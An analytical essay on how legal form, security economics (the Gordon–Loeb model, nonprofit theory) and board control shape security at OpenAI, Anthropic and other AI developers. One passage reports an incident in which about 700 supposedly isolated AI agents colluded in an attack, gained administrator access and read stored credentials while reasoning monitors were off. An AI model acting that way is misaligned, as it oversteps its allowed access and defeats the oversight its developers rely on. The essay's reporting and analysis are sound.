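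The absence of reported thefts is also stronger evidence about some attackers than about others. Hobbyists and criminals tend to reveal what they have. LLaMA was on a public message board within about a week, and Lapsus$ published samples of Mercor's files to support its claims. If similar attackers had stolen a frontier model, someone would probably have posted it or demanded a ransom by now. The absence of either is reasonable evidence that developers have so far kept out attackers up to about SL3, or at least that such attackers have preferred easier targets. It is hardly any evidence about the state agencies at SL4 and SL5, because they would not announce a successful theft.

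## How much a company has reason to spend on security

Keeping out a top state agency costs a developer far more than keeping out only criminals. Economists treat security spending as an investment decision, in which a company has reason to keep spending as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. How much it has reason to spend therefore depends on whose losses it counts, which its legal form might affect.

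### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built a widely used model of this decision. They consider a company with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. The company would lose an amount L in a breach, and the probability of a breach is v if it spends nothing beyond what it already does. (In the original, L also allows for the chance that nobody attacks. A frontier AI company can assume that somebody will.)

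If the company spends an extra amount z, the probability of a breach falls to S(z, v). The net benefit of the spending is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The net benefit of security spending is the reduction in the company's expected loss minus the amount spent. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the last, because a sensible company buys the cheap and effective measures first. They also assume that no amount of spending brings the probability to zero. The net benefit is greatest when one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

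"The Economics of Information Security Investment" uses two formulas for S, the chance of a breach after a company spends z on security. They are v/(az + 1)^β and v^(az + 1), where v is the chance of a breach without that spending, and a and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. In both, the best z never exceeds vL/e, where L is the loss from a breach and e is about 2.718. That limit is about 37% of the expected loss, so a company that expects to lose $200 million should spend at most about $74 million on prevention, and usually much less.

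Under the v^(az + 1) family, a company may do best to spend little or nothing on its most vulnerable information. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a plan to sell part of a business. So many people inside and outside the company hear about such a plan that preventing a leak might cost more than the leak itself. Some of an AI company's research ideas may be similarly hard to protect, since engineers take them to their next job. A company could reasonably stop trying to keep every idea private and spend the money on guarding its weights.

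### An invented company

Suppose a company's breach probability follows the formula S = v/(az + 1), with v = 0.4 and a = 0.0000001 per dollar. The first $10 million then halves the risk from 40% to 20%, the next $10 million brings it down to 13.3%, and another $10 million brings it to 10%. Setting the value of the last dollar's protection equal to one dollar gives

z = (√(avL) − 1) / a

If a breach would cost the company $500 million, avL is 20 and its best level of spending is about $35 million. This leaves an 8.9% risk of a breach, because reducing the risk further would cost more than it saves. The $35 million is 17% of the expected loss, and the ceiling for this formula is 25% rather than 37%.

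Now suppose the same breach would also cost other people $4.5 billion. They might be users whose conversations leak, businesses whose code leaks, or victims of whoever runs a stolen model. Once the company has spent its $35 million, another million would lower the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. That is worth about $1 million to the company and about $10 million to everyone combined, including the company. A company that counts only its own losses won't spend the extra million, since nine-tenths of the benefit would go to other people. An external loss can therefore lead a company to underspend even when its calculations are correct.

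Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later developed an extension that adds external losses to the company's own, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains. The table applies that idea to the invented company, and its last column multiplies the remaining risk by the full $5 billion.

| Who decides | Loss counted | Spending | Remaining risk | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company that counts only its own loss | $500 million | $35 million | 8.9% | $447 million |
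| A company that gives outsiders half weight | $2.75 billion | $95 million | 3.8% | $191 million |
| A company that counts everyone fully | $5 billion | $131 million | 2.8% | $141 million |
| A nonprofit that counts everyone but has only $20 million | $5 billion | $20 million | 13.3% | $667 million |

Legal form can change both whose losses the directors count and how much money they have, and these two effects can work against each other. In the table, the nonprofit's directors count everyone's losses, yet it leaves the public worse off than the company whose directors count only its own. The nonprofit would need a security budget of more than $35 million to do better than that company.

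The half-weight row is the closest to a public benefit corporation, whose directors can do a lot of good without valuing a stranger's dollar as much as a shareholder's. Half weight lowers the risk most of the way from 8.9% to 2.8%, because the first millions spent on security remove most of the risk.

All of these figures are made up, and no AI developer publishes its own v, a or L. The table is also based on the assumption that a nonprofit's directors count outsiders' losses. OpenAI's handling of the 2023 forum theft suggests that this may be too optimistic.

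If a court makes a company compensate its users for a breach, their loss becomes part of the company's own L, and it has reason to spend more on security whatever its charter requires. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) uses legal cases to estimate the size of outsiders' losses and the share that the legal system puts back on the company. That share depends on which breach laws apply to which organisations.

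### Where the 37% rule breaks down

The 37% limit is not universal. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for every formula that met their assumptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson kept to those assumptions and found cases in which the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical condition, about how smoothly the risk must fall as spending rises, the figure came close to 100%.

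The 100% case arises when each dollar removes the same amount of risk. A company that has reason to spend the first dollar then has the same reason to spend the last, so it should keep spending until the risk is gone. The 37% ceiling comes from returns that diminish quickly. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, other mathematicians have since extended the rule to many more formulas, so it is a fair guide where returns diminish in the usual way.

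Gordon and Loeb's result may not apply to protecting model weights, because they assume that a company can add security a little at a time, with no large fixed cost at the start. A developer can't buy the buildings and hardware for SL5 gradually, and a half-finished secure building is worth less than half as much as a finished one. When the fixed cost is large, the sensible amount to spend can rise well above the usual share, or drop to nothing because the company can't justify starting.

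Attackers also respond to what defenders do, but the Gordon–Loeb model holds the threat constant. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and benefits. A defender may then do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss, and the best amount can jump from that to nothing as the defender's starting vulnerability changes. The study concludes that the Gordon–Loeb figure is too low in a wide range of cases.

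The original model also covers only a single moment. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) spreads the decision over several periods and finds that an expected change in technology can lower the best level of spending. An AI company might, for example, put off searching for old flaws because its own model next year will do it more cheaply. But attackers will be able to use that model too, as Hacktron's use of Claude showed.

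The model's most serious limit is that Gordon and Loeb did not intend it for catastrophic losses or for national assets, because it assumes a decision-maker who is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. Few people are indifferent when the gamble could end in disaster, and someone who dislikes the gamble would spend more on security. The model therefore works better for a leak of customers' email addresses than for the theft of an AI model that could help someone build a weapon. Even for email addresses, the company has to estimate v and L itself, and Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple procedure for doing so.

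### Owners who cannot take the profit

The Gordon–Loeb model covers how much a company should spend on security to minimise the losses it counts. Economists who study nonprofits have instead examined whether customers can trust a seller that gains by giving them less than they think they are buying.

In 1980, Henry Hansmann proposed the leading explanation for why people might prefer a nonprofit to a for-profit company. It rests on a problem he called contract failure, as Hwang and Lund explain in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025). For example, a patient who arrives at a hospital in an emergency can't shop around or judge the treatment, and an owner who keeps the profits has a reason to take advantage of this. The managers of a nonprofit hospital have less reason to do so because they can't pay the profits out to themselves, so a patient might sensibly prefer a nonprofit hospital.

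Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*, modeled this mathematically and showed that even a completely selfish founder might choose to run a nonprofit. In their model, the founder agrees on a price with customers and can then cut costs in ways that lower quality but break no promise a court could check. A for-profit founder keeps the savings as cash, while a nonprofit founder can only spend them on perks, such as a better office or longer holidays, which are worth less to her than cash.

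Suppose a nonprofit founder values a dollar of perks at 50 cents. She will then make a cost cut only if it saves at least two dollars for every dollar's worth of effort, while a for-profit founder needs it to save only one. The nonprofit therefore cuts fewer corners. Customers expect this and pay more from the start. If they care enough about the quality they can't see, the higher price makes up for the cash she has given up.

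The model also implies that nonprofit status becomes less attractive as a business becomes more profitable, because there is a limit to how many perks a founder can enjoy. This fits OpenAI's history quite well, since it began as a nonprofit when it had little to sell. Other explanations also fit, such as the need to raise money for computing power.

### Whether security is a hidden quality

Customers can't see most of a company's security. A chatbot gives the same answers whether the database behind it is open or locked, so DeepSeek's users couldn't tell which they were using. Customers may not find out afterwards either.

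A contract can require encryption, two-step login or a yearly audit, and a court can establish whether the company provided them. It is much harder to write a clause that requires good judgement, such as recognising that an intruder might use an unimportant-looking help forum to reach something valuable. The theory therefore fits only the part of security that depends on judgement, which is probably where many breaches start.

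Glaeser and Shleifer's model fits security less well in another respect, because it assumes that cutting quality takes effort. The nonprofit's founder makes less of that effort because she gains less from it. But security often deteriorates when nobody does anything. OpenAI left a year-old flaw in the forum software and Anthropic left website files public by default, and neither lapse took any effort. A manager who can't take home the profits has less reason to cut the security team, but no extra reason to check the settings.

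*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, makes a similar objection to the whole theory. It argues that nonprofit managers will also be tempted to provide poor quality, because doing so saves them effort as well as money. It concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that customers can't use the legal form as a signal of quality, because careless organisations can adopt it as easily as careful ones. That seems too sweeping if managers care about anything besides income and leisure, but it is a good reason not to treat nonprofit status as evidence of good security.

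The theory also explains only why a seller would protect its customers, who pay more to a seller they trust. A breach can hurt other people too, such as someone whose illness appears in a relative's conversation with ChatGPT, or the people a stolen model might harm. They pay nothing and never chose a provider, so a seller can't charge more for protecting them and would need another motive to do so.

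Hwang and Lund suggest that this motive could be a sincere purpose, which they argue can replace the discipline that shareholders provide by giving managers a direction, motivating staff and giving outsiders a standard to hold the organisation to. They begin with Anthropic and extend the argument to benefit corporations that limit what shareholders can do. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about foreign theft may be an example of this motive. An employee of an ordinary company could have raised the same concern, but would have had to argue that theft was bad for business.

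A mission such as developing AI safely doesn't determine a company's security budget. Managers could spend the same $50 million on protecting the model weights, studying how models misbehave or buying chips, and sincerely say that any of these serves the mission.

In the economists' theory, nonprofits are trustworthy because their managers have weak financial incentives. The theory may apply only partly to OpenAI Group and Anthropic, which are not quite nonprofits. Their managers have a stated purpose, but both companies have investors who expect a return, and the managers' financial incentives are not weak.

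### Waste, capital and pay

Weak incentives also make managers less careful with money. SIOE, an academic society for institutional economics, describes a tradeoff in which weak incentives raise costs but reduce the temptation to cut hidden quality. Hwang and Lund point out that a nonprofit has no shareholders to vote out a wasteful manager. State attorneys general are supposed to supervise nonprofits, but they generally lack the staff and incentive to do so closely.

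If waste meant that the hypothetical nonprofit got only half as much protection for each dollar, its $20 million would leave it with a 20% risk instead of 13.3%. But shareholders who press for savings may cut security along with the waste, since they can't see how secure the company is any better than customers can.

Raising money is a bigger obstacle, because a nonprofit has to rely on donations, loans and whatever surplus it earns. Anthropic's share offering was worth more than 700 times the ideal security budget in the example. The company doesn't have to spend that money on security, and presumably won't spend most of it that way, but a developer with that much money can't claim to be unable to afford better security.

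A nonprofit may also struggle to hire. According to Hwang and Lund, its managers can receive salaries, benefits and only limited performance pay. It can't offer anyone shares that might multiply in value, and the few engineers who know how to defend a data centre against a state agency can get such shares elsewhere. Some people will accept less to work for a cause they believe in, but it would be risky to staff a security team only with them.

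OpenAI and Anthropic avoid most of these problems because a public benefit corporation can issue shares to investors and staff. A charity that tried to train frontier models on donations would be in a much weaker position. But shares also give investors and staff a personal interest in profit, so a developer that issues them gives up some of the restraint that made the nonprofit form attractive.

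### What growth adds

Investors usually want growth, and growth changes both v and L. A company with more users has more conversations to leak. Keeping conversations for longer also increases the amount that can leak, because an intruder who gets in once can copy years of records. Deleting old conversations lowers L even if the defences don't improve, but the company then gives up data it might use to improve its models or sell advertising.

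A growing company also takes on more suppliers. If each one had a 2% chance a year of exposing the company's data, independently of the others, a company with ten suppliers would have an 18% chance of at least one exposure a year. With 40 suppliers, the chance would be 55%. Real suppliers' risks are not independent, as the LiteLLM attack showed, so exposures are likely to come in clusters. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adapts the original model to this pattern.

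More frequent releases create more chances for mistakes. If one release in a thousand contained a serious error, a company that released software once a week would have one about every 19 years. With equally careful engineers, a company that made five releases a day would have nearly two a year. Anthropic's two leaks of Claude Code were release errors. Releasing quickly also helps a company fix flaws sooner. OpenAI fixed its login weakness within a day, which a company that took a month over every release could not have done. Small, frequent releases are safer if automated checks keep pace with them, but more dangerous if a tired person does the checking.

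Suppose growth doubles the invented company's own loss to $1 billion and raises v from 40% to 60%. If the company keeps its $35 million budget, its remaining risk rises from 8.9% to 13.4%, and its expected loss triples from $45 million to $134 million. It would do best to spend about $67 million, nearly twice as much as before. That would cut the risk to 7.7%, below the original 8.9%, but the expected loss would still be $77 million. A growing company can therefore improve its security every year and still face a larger expected loss.

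It is hard to say how much of this growth comes from legal form. An AI developer that refused outside investment would probably have fewer users, fewer suppliers and less data worth stealing, which would help protect it from breaches. But ChatGPT became popular under nonprofit control, so such control is compatible with very fast growth.

### Customers who can leave

One counterargument is that customers already make companies take security seriously. A bank that wants to use Claude or ChatGPT on its own code can have its security staff question the company, demand an audit and put requirements in the contract. If it doesn't like the answers, it can buy from someone else. Meta's pause in its work with Mercor shows how quickly a large customer can act.

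The Gordon–Loeb model already accounts for this, because L includes the profit from future sales that a breach would destroy. If the invented company would lose business customers worth another $500 million, its own loss doubles to $1 billion. It then has reason to spend $53 million instead of $35 million, and its risk falls from 8.9% to 6.3%, with no change to its charter. For a developer that depends on such customers, the threat of losing them probably affects the security budget more than anything in the theory of nonprofits, and it affects an ordinary company in the same way. Audits and security questionnaires also weaken the case for nonprofit status, since a customer who can inspect a seller needs to rely less on its legal form.

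Customers can only punish a company for the breaches they hear about. Switching may also be expensive once they have built their software around one provider, and every rival has had incidents of its own. A person with a free ChatGPT account has much less influence than a bank, although her conversations may be more sensitive than the bank's code.

Business customers also care mainly about their own data. If someone stole a developer's weights, the service would still work just as well, so most customers would have little reason to cancel. They might worry about what else the thief had accessed, and a defence ministry would worry more than a retailer. Even so, the fear of losing business gives a developer much less reason to protect its weights than to protect customers' files.

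## Who controls security decisions at OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals

Fear of losing customers does little to make a developer protect its model weights, so someone inside the company has to insist on it. Who can do that depends on who appoints the directors, whose interests they must weigh, who can order security work or stop a release, and who can go to court if the directors neglect security. The table shows these arrangements as of December 2026.

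| Developer | Who appoints the directors | Whose interests they must weigh | Who can order security work or stop a release | Who can take them to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board | On safety and security, only the mission; otherwise also shareholders and people affected | Managers, the company's board, and a committee of the Foundation's board | Two state attorneys general; large shareholders |
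| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the founders' vote decides the other three | Shareholders, people affected and the public benefit | Managers and the board | Shareholders, including fairly small ones |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom two founders hold just over half the votes | Alphabet's shareholders | Managers and Alphabet's board | Alphabet's shareholders |
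| Meta | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | Shareholders | Managers and the board | Shareholders |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, whom Elon Musk can outvote | SpaceX's shareholders | Managers and SpaceX's board | SpaceX's shareholders |

Managers make nearly all the security decisions at all five developers. The legal structures mainly change who can overrule them, and on what grounds.

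### OpenAI's first ten years

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and announced pledges of $1 billion. Donors eventually gave about $130 million. Training large models cost far more than that, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest backers. Microsoft put in $1 billion that year and later raised its commitment to about $13 billion.

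OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. On paper, no large AI developer today is bound more strongly to its mission than OpenAI was then. A director who wanted to double the security budget would not have had to show that it was good for investors.

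In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its greatest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out then left the board. The episode set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

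Nobody seriously doubted that OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. But they could not run the company without its staff, many of whom held equity whose value depended on commercial success. A board that wanted to close a popular product for six months while engineers rebuilt its security might have met the same resistance from staff.

### The Aschenbrenner memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo was a smaller test of the same board, and it was directly about security. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written the memo in 2023 because he thought OpenAI's protection against foreign theft of weights and research secrets was "egregiously insufficient". He said he first showed it to colleagues and a few senior managers, who mostly called it helpful. Some weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident, he sent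 it to a couple of board members.

He said the directors then pressed the managers about security, and the managers were unhappy that he had gone to the board. The personnel department gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 and accused him of leaking, because he had sent three outside researchers a document about preparing for AGI. He replied that he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often asked for comments in this way. He also said OpenAI had told him he would only have received a warning if he had not written the security memo.

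OpenAI disputes this. A spokeswoman told the New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined the company. Her account fits the forum intrusion of early 2023 but not Aschenbrenner's chronology, in which the incident came after his memo. They may have meant different incidents. Outsiders can't settle why he lost his job, because neither side has published the memo or the warning.

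If his account is right, part of the system worked, because an employee reached the directors and what he wrote led them to ask questions. But the directors depended on the managers to answer those questions and make any changes, and the managers also controlled his job. Even if OpenAI's account is right, an engineer with similar worries could see what happened to him and decide to say nothing.

### What the attorneys general required

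In October 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC and removed the caps on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring.

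The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, which gives the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them. Even if new investors diluted the Foundation's 26% stake to 5%, it would still choose the company's board. The Foundation's own directors could decide to give up the special shares.

OpenAI needed the agreement of two attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, because they supervise charities' assets. Delaware had a say because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and California because OpenAI operates there. California's Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". His agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), sets out these conditions on safety and security:

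- When the company's directors decide a safety or security issue, they may consider only the mission. Shareholders' financial interests don't count.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require precautions, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
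- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured similar terms. Both states also wanted more separation between the boards of the Foundation and the company, which had nearly the same members. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had a year to ensure that two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, did not serve on the company's board.

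OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they make security decisions, which is unusual for a public benefit corporation. On most other subjects, they still balance the mission against shareholders' returns. On security, they are supposed to act more like the decision-maker in the Gordon–Loeb example who counts everyone's losses in full, though the mission doesn't specify how much they should spend.

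California can enforce its agreement in the Superior Court in San Francisco. It can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review certain large transactions, and the Foundation must give it 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or mission. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. But none of the conditions sets a security standard or a minimum budget, and none specifically requires OpenAI to report a breach. An attorney general who learned of a breach from the news would have to argue that the directors had put money ahead of the mission, which would be hard to prove if the cause was a missed software update.

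### What the committee has done

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In May 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

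His testimony weakens one criticism of nonprofit control. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The testimony is some evidence that it has, but it comes from the committee's own chair, who did not explain what the delays were for.

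It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's security falls within the committee's authority. Its remit covers safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". That seems to include protecting model weights, but it may not include a help forum or a web analytics supplier, even though an attacker got into OpenAI's code through a help forum and stole customers' details from an analytics supplier. In an earlier update, Not For Private Gain noted that the attorneys general count everything the committee does as a safety and security issue. But it is still unclear which problems managers have to bring to the committee, and by September 2026 OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the remit's wording.

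The Hugging Face incident was the committee's hardest test. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems and read hundreds of stored credentials.

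OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the test. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to it but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing three days later. The software that normally monitors a model's written reasoning was not running during these tests.

OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the committee's right of approval was useless in those weeks because its members did not know a test was in trouble. That would suggest a fault in the structure that better members could not fix by themselves. If the members were told, they let the tests continue, which would reflect worse on them.

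The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Under the agreement with California, the company has to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So the committee could probably demand investigators and engineers. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not think it needs them. He testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

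OpenAI's two boards still overlapped almost completely in early September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. Kolter was the only director who served solely on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had added two directors that summer, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but both joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. A director whose own business relies on ChatGPT may care a lot about the safety of that business's files, but he also has a reason to dislike delays.

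The committee also had little written policy to enforce. OpenAI's main safety framework had left the security measures for "Critical" models to a later update. In August the company made a preliminary finding that its Astra model might have reached that level in cyber skills, but it had not updated the framework since April 2025. It slowed training, promised new safeguards and better protected the model's weights. Those steps were sensible, but a committee can judge them better against a standard the company wrote before it had a model to sell.

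### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic has never been a nonprofit. It gave partial control of its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic stock. The trust holds a single special share that carries no claim on profits but entitles it to elect four of the seven directors. Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that one of those four seats needs a further approval. Sitting trustees choose new trustees for renewable one-year terms.

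The seven founders hold another special share through their own company. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders keep this vote even if they give away nearly all their ordinary shares. If a majority of them can't agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once their company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

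Anthropic's other shareholders have very little say. The company warned buyers that holders of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, but their shares have no vote on general matters. These shareholders therefore can't force the company to cut its security budget in a bad year, or to spend more if its security is poor.

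Suppliers may have more influence than shareholders, because Anthropic owes them money. Its commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $71 billion due within twelve months of September 2026. Zinner found no sign that a supplier has used its contracts to pressure the company. But the trust can't cancel these payments by vote, and their size gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep selling.

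A vacancy can also remove a majority that exists on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October, when one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. The trust had elected three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

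When Anthropic filed to list its shares, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of two of the directors the trust had elected, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* also reports that Anthropic used an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and governance committee. That committee gets advance notice when the trust chooses a new trustee, but Zinner does not describe any power to block the choice.

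Anthropic's trust has no published equivalent of the OpenAI committee's right to halt a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. The trust could presumably do this by replacing directors who refused to act, but that would be slow and drastic. The trust agreement may grant other powers, but it was not public in October.

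In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' careers partly support his view. They are the head of a health charity, a former central banker, a physicist and the head of a national security think tank. The last two know something about foreign espionage, but none of the four is known for running a company's computer security.

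A user whose conversations leaked could not sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, because under Delaware law directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to outsiders on account of its public purpose. Only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the public benefit, and only if together they own at least 2% of the company or, once it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less. At the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic announced in May, 2% would have cost about $19 billion. Now that the company is listed, about 22,500 shares are enough at the closing price on 20 November. A moderately rich person can therefore acquire a right that only very large investors had before the listing.

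Winning such a lawsuit would be harder, because a court will generally accept a decision if the directors informed themselves, had no personal interest in it and were not wholly unreasonable. Anthropic's directors could meet that test by taking advice and deciding in good faith that the money was better spent elsewhere.

### What Anthropic told investors

The law required Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, to list its risks in its share-sale filing of October 2026, and nearly a third of the document is about risk. Besides warning about state theft of weights, Anthropic told investors that its models now write a large and growing share of its code. A misbehaving model could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

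Anthropic also doubted that insurers could cover a catastrophic incident, and said even the whole industry might lack the capacity. This matters because a court can order a company to pay for all the harm it causes others, but the company can pay only what it and its insurers have. If the possible harm exceeds that, the threat of a lawsuit won't make its managers take all of it into account.

Warnings like these are weak evidence about how secure the company is. Lawyers list every plausible danger in a filing because investors may sue over an omission, so the warning about weight theft doesn't suggest that anyone has stolen weights. Statements about past events are more informative. Zhou reports that Anthropic admitted its measures for complying with export controls had not always been effective and that outsiders had got around them. Anthropic also described a Chinese state-backed group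 that used Claude Code in 2025 to try to break into about 30 other organisations and succeeded in a few cases.

According to the filing, the US Department of Commerce restricted worldwide exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. In response, Anthropic suspended access for all its customers, which did not require a vote by the trust or the founders. It restored access once the department lifted the restrictions.

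Anthropic also reports on its mission each year. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) covers five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits, and ends with comments from the trust. None of the five goals mentions protecting customers' data or the model weights. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei says that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Fixing those flaws probably does more for the public than fixing Anthropic's website would, but it also shows that a company can energetically pursue a mission that has little to do with its own defences.

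### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

A few people control the ordinary companies too. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. The controlling shareholders at each company could order a large increase in security spending that no outside investor could block, or they could refuse one. Anthropic's founders have similar power over general shareholder votes, but Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no trust or foundation that elects a majority of the board.

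Google DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more independence. One idea was a legal structure of the kind that nonprofits use, which might have made DeepMind more like OpenAI, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Musk registered xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023, and it had dropped that status by May 2024, long before it became part of SpaceX. A founder who can add a public purpose by filing a form can often remove it the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic have made removal harder. OpenAI, for example, needs the Foundation's approval and has to give an attorney general advance notice.

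Shareholders of an ordinary company can sue its directors for failing to oversee a serious risk, though they rarely win. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed such a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian spies had used to get into its customers' networks. But in 2025 Meta's current and former directors agreed to a $190 million settlement with shareholders who accused them of letting the company break its privacy promises to users. The money went to the company, not to its users, but the settlement was still a penalty for poor oversight of personal data, and the shareholders did not need a public benefit clause to get it.

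A regulator can also require an ordinary company to have something like what OpenAI has in its charter. After the same privacy failures, the US Federal Trade Commission made Meta set up an independent privacy committee on its board and limited Zuckerberg's power to remove its members. The commission acted because Meta had already harmed people, whereas the attorneys general set their terms for OpenAI in advance.

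### OpenAI's handling of incidents before and after 2025

OpenAI has become more open about security incidents since it restructured. It kept the 2023 forum intrusion quiet, but announced the Mixpanel theft promptly in November 2025, a month after the restructuring, and published detailed accounts of the TanStack and Hugging Face incidents in 2026.

The attorneys general and the new structure may not be the reason for this, since OpenAI was already quick to disclose some incidents in 2023. It published an explanation of ChatGPT's cache bug within days. The same nonprofit board controlled OpenAI during the forum intrusion and the cache bug, but ChatGPT's users had seen the bug for themselves, and it involved some of their payment details.

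In most of the later incidents, too, outsiders already knew or had to be told. OpenAI was much slower with the Medicare breach of June 2026, which happened about eight months after it became a public benefit corporation.

More than OpenAI's legal form had changed by 2026. It had far more users than in early 2023 and was selling to large businesses whose contracts often require prompt notice of breaches. California and the European Union had introduced new duties for frontier developers. Journalists and politicians were paying far more attention, and a company that hopes to list its shares must expect investors' lawyers to read its old statements. Any of these could have made OpenAI more open even if its legal form had stayed as it was in 2019.

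OpenAI's legal structure also changed less than the word "restructuring" suggests, because the nonprofit controlled the business before and after. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns and gave the attorneys general a say. The new rule that directors must put the mission first on security matters mostly preserved a duty they already had.

A much better test would be an incident that affected no customers, that no outsider had noticed and that no law required OpenAI to disclose. If OpenAI published it anyway, its mission would be a plausible reason, but the public would probably never learn of an incident that OpenAI kept quiet.

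### Whether the mission reaches daily security

The best argument for giving control to a board bound by a mission is that some security decisions are large, expensive and rare enough for directors to make themselves. A board can decide whether to build data centres that could withstand attacks by a top state agency, or whether to hold back a model until its weights are safer. A committee barred from considering shareholders' returns has one less reason to reject such measures when most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Kolter's two delays suggest that such a committee can at least slow a release without provoking a revolt like OpenAI's in 2023.

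This kind of control also protects managers who want to be careful. In principle, OpenAI's head of security could tell the committee that a costly project is right for the public, and the charter would support her. Aschenbrenner's experience suggests that she would want some protection first, but the conditions agreed with California don't include any for employees who take concerns to the committee.

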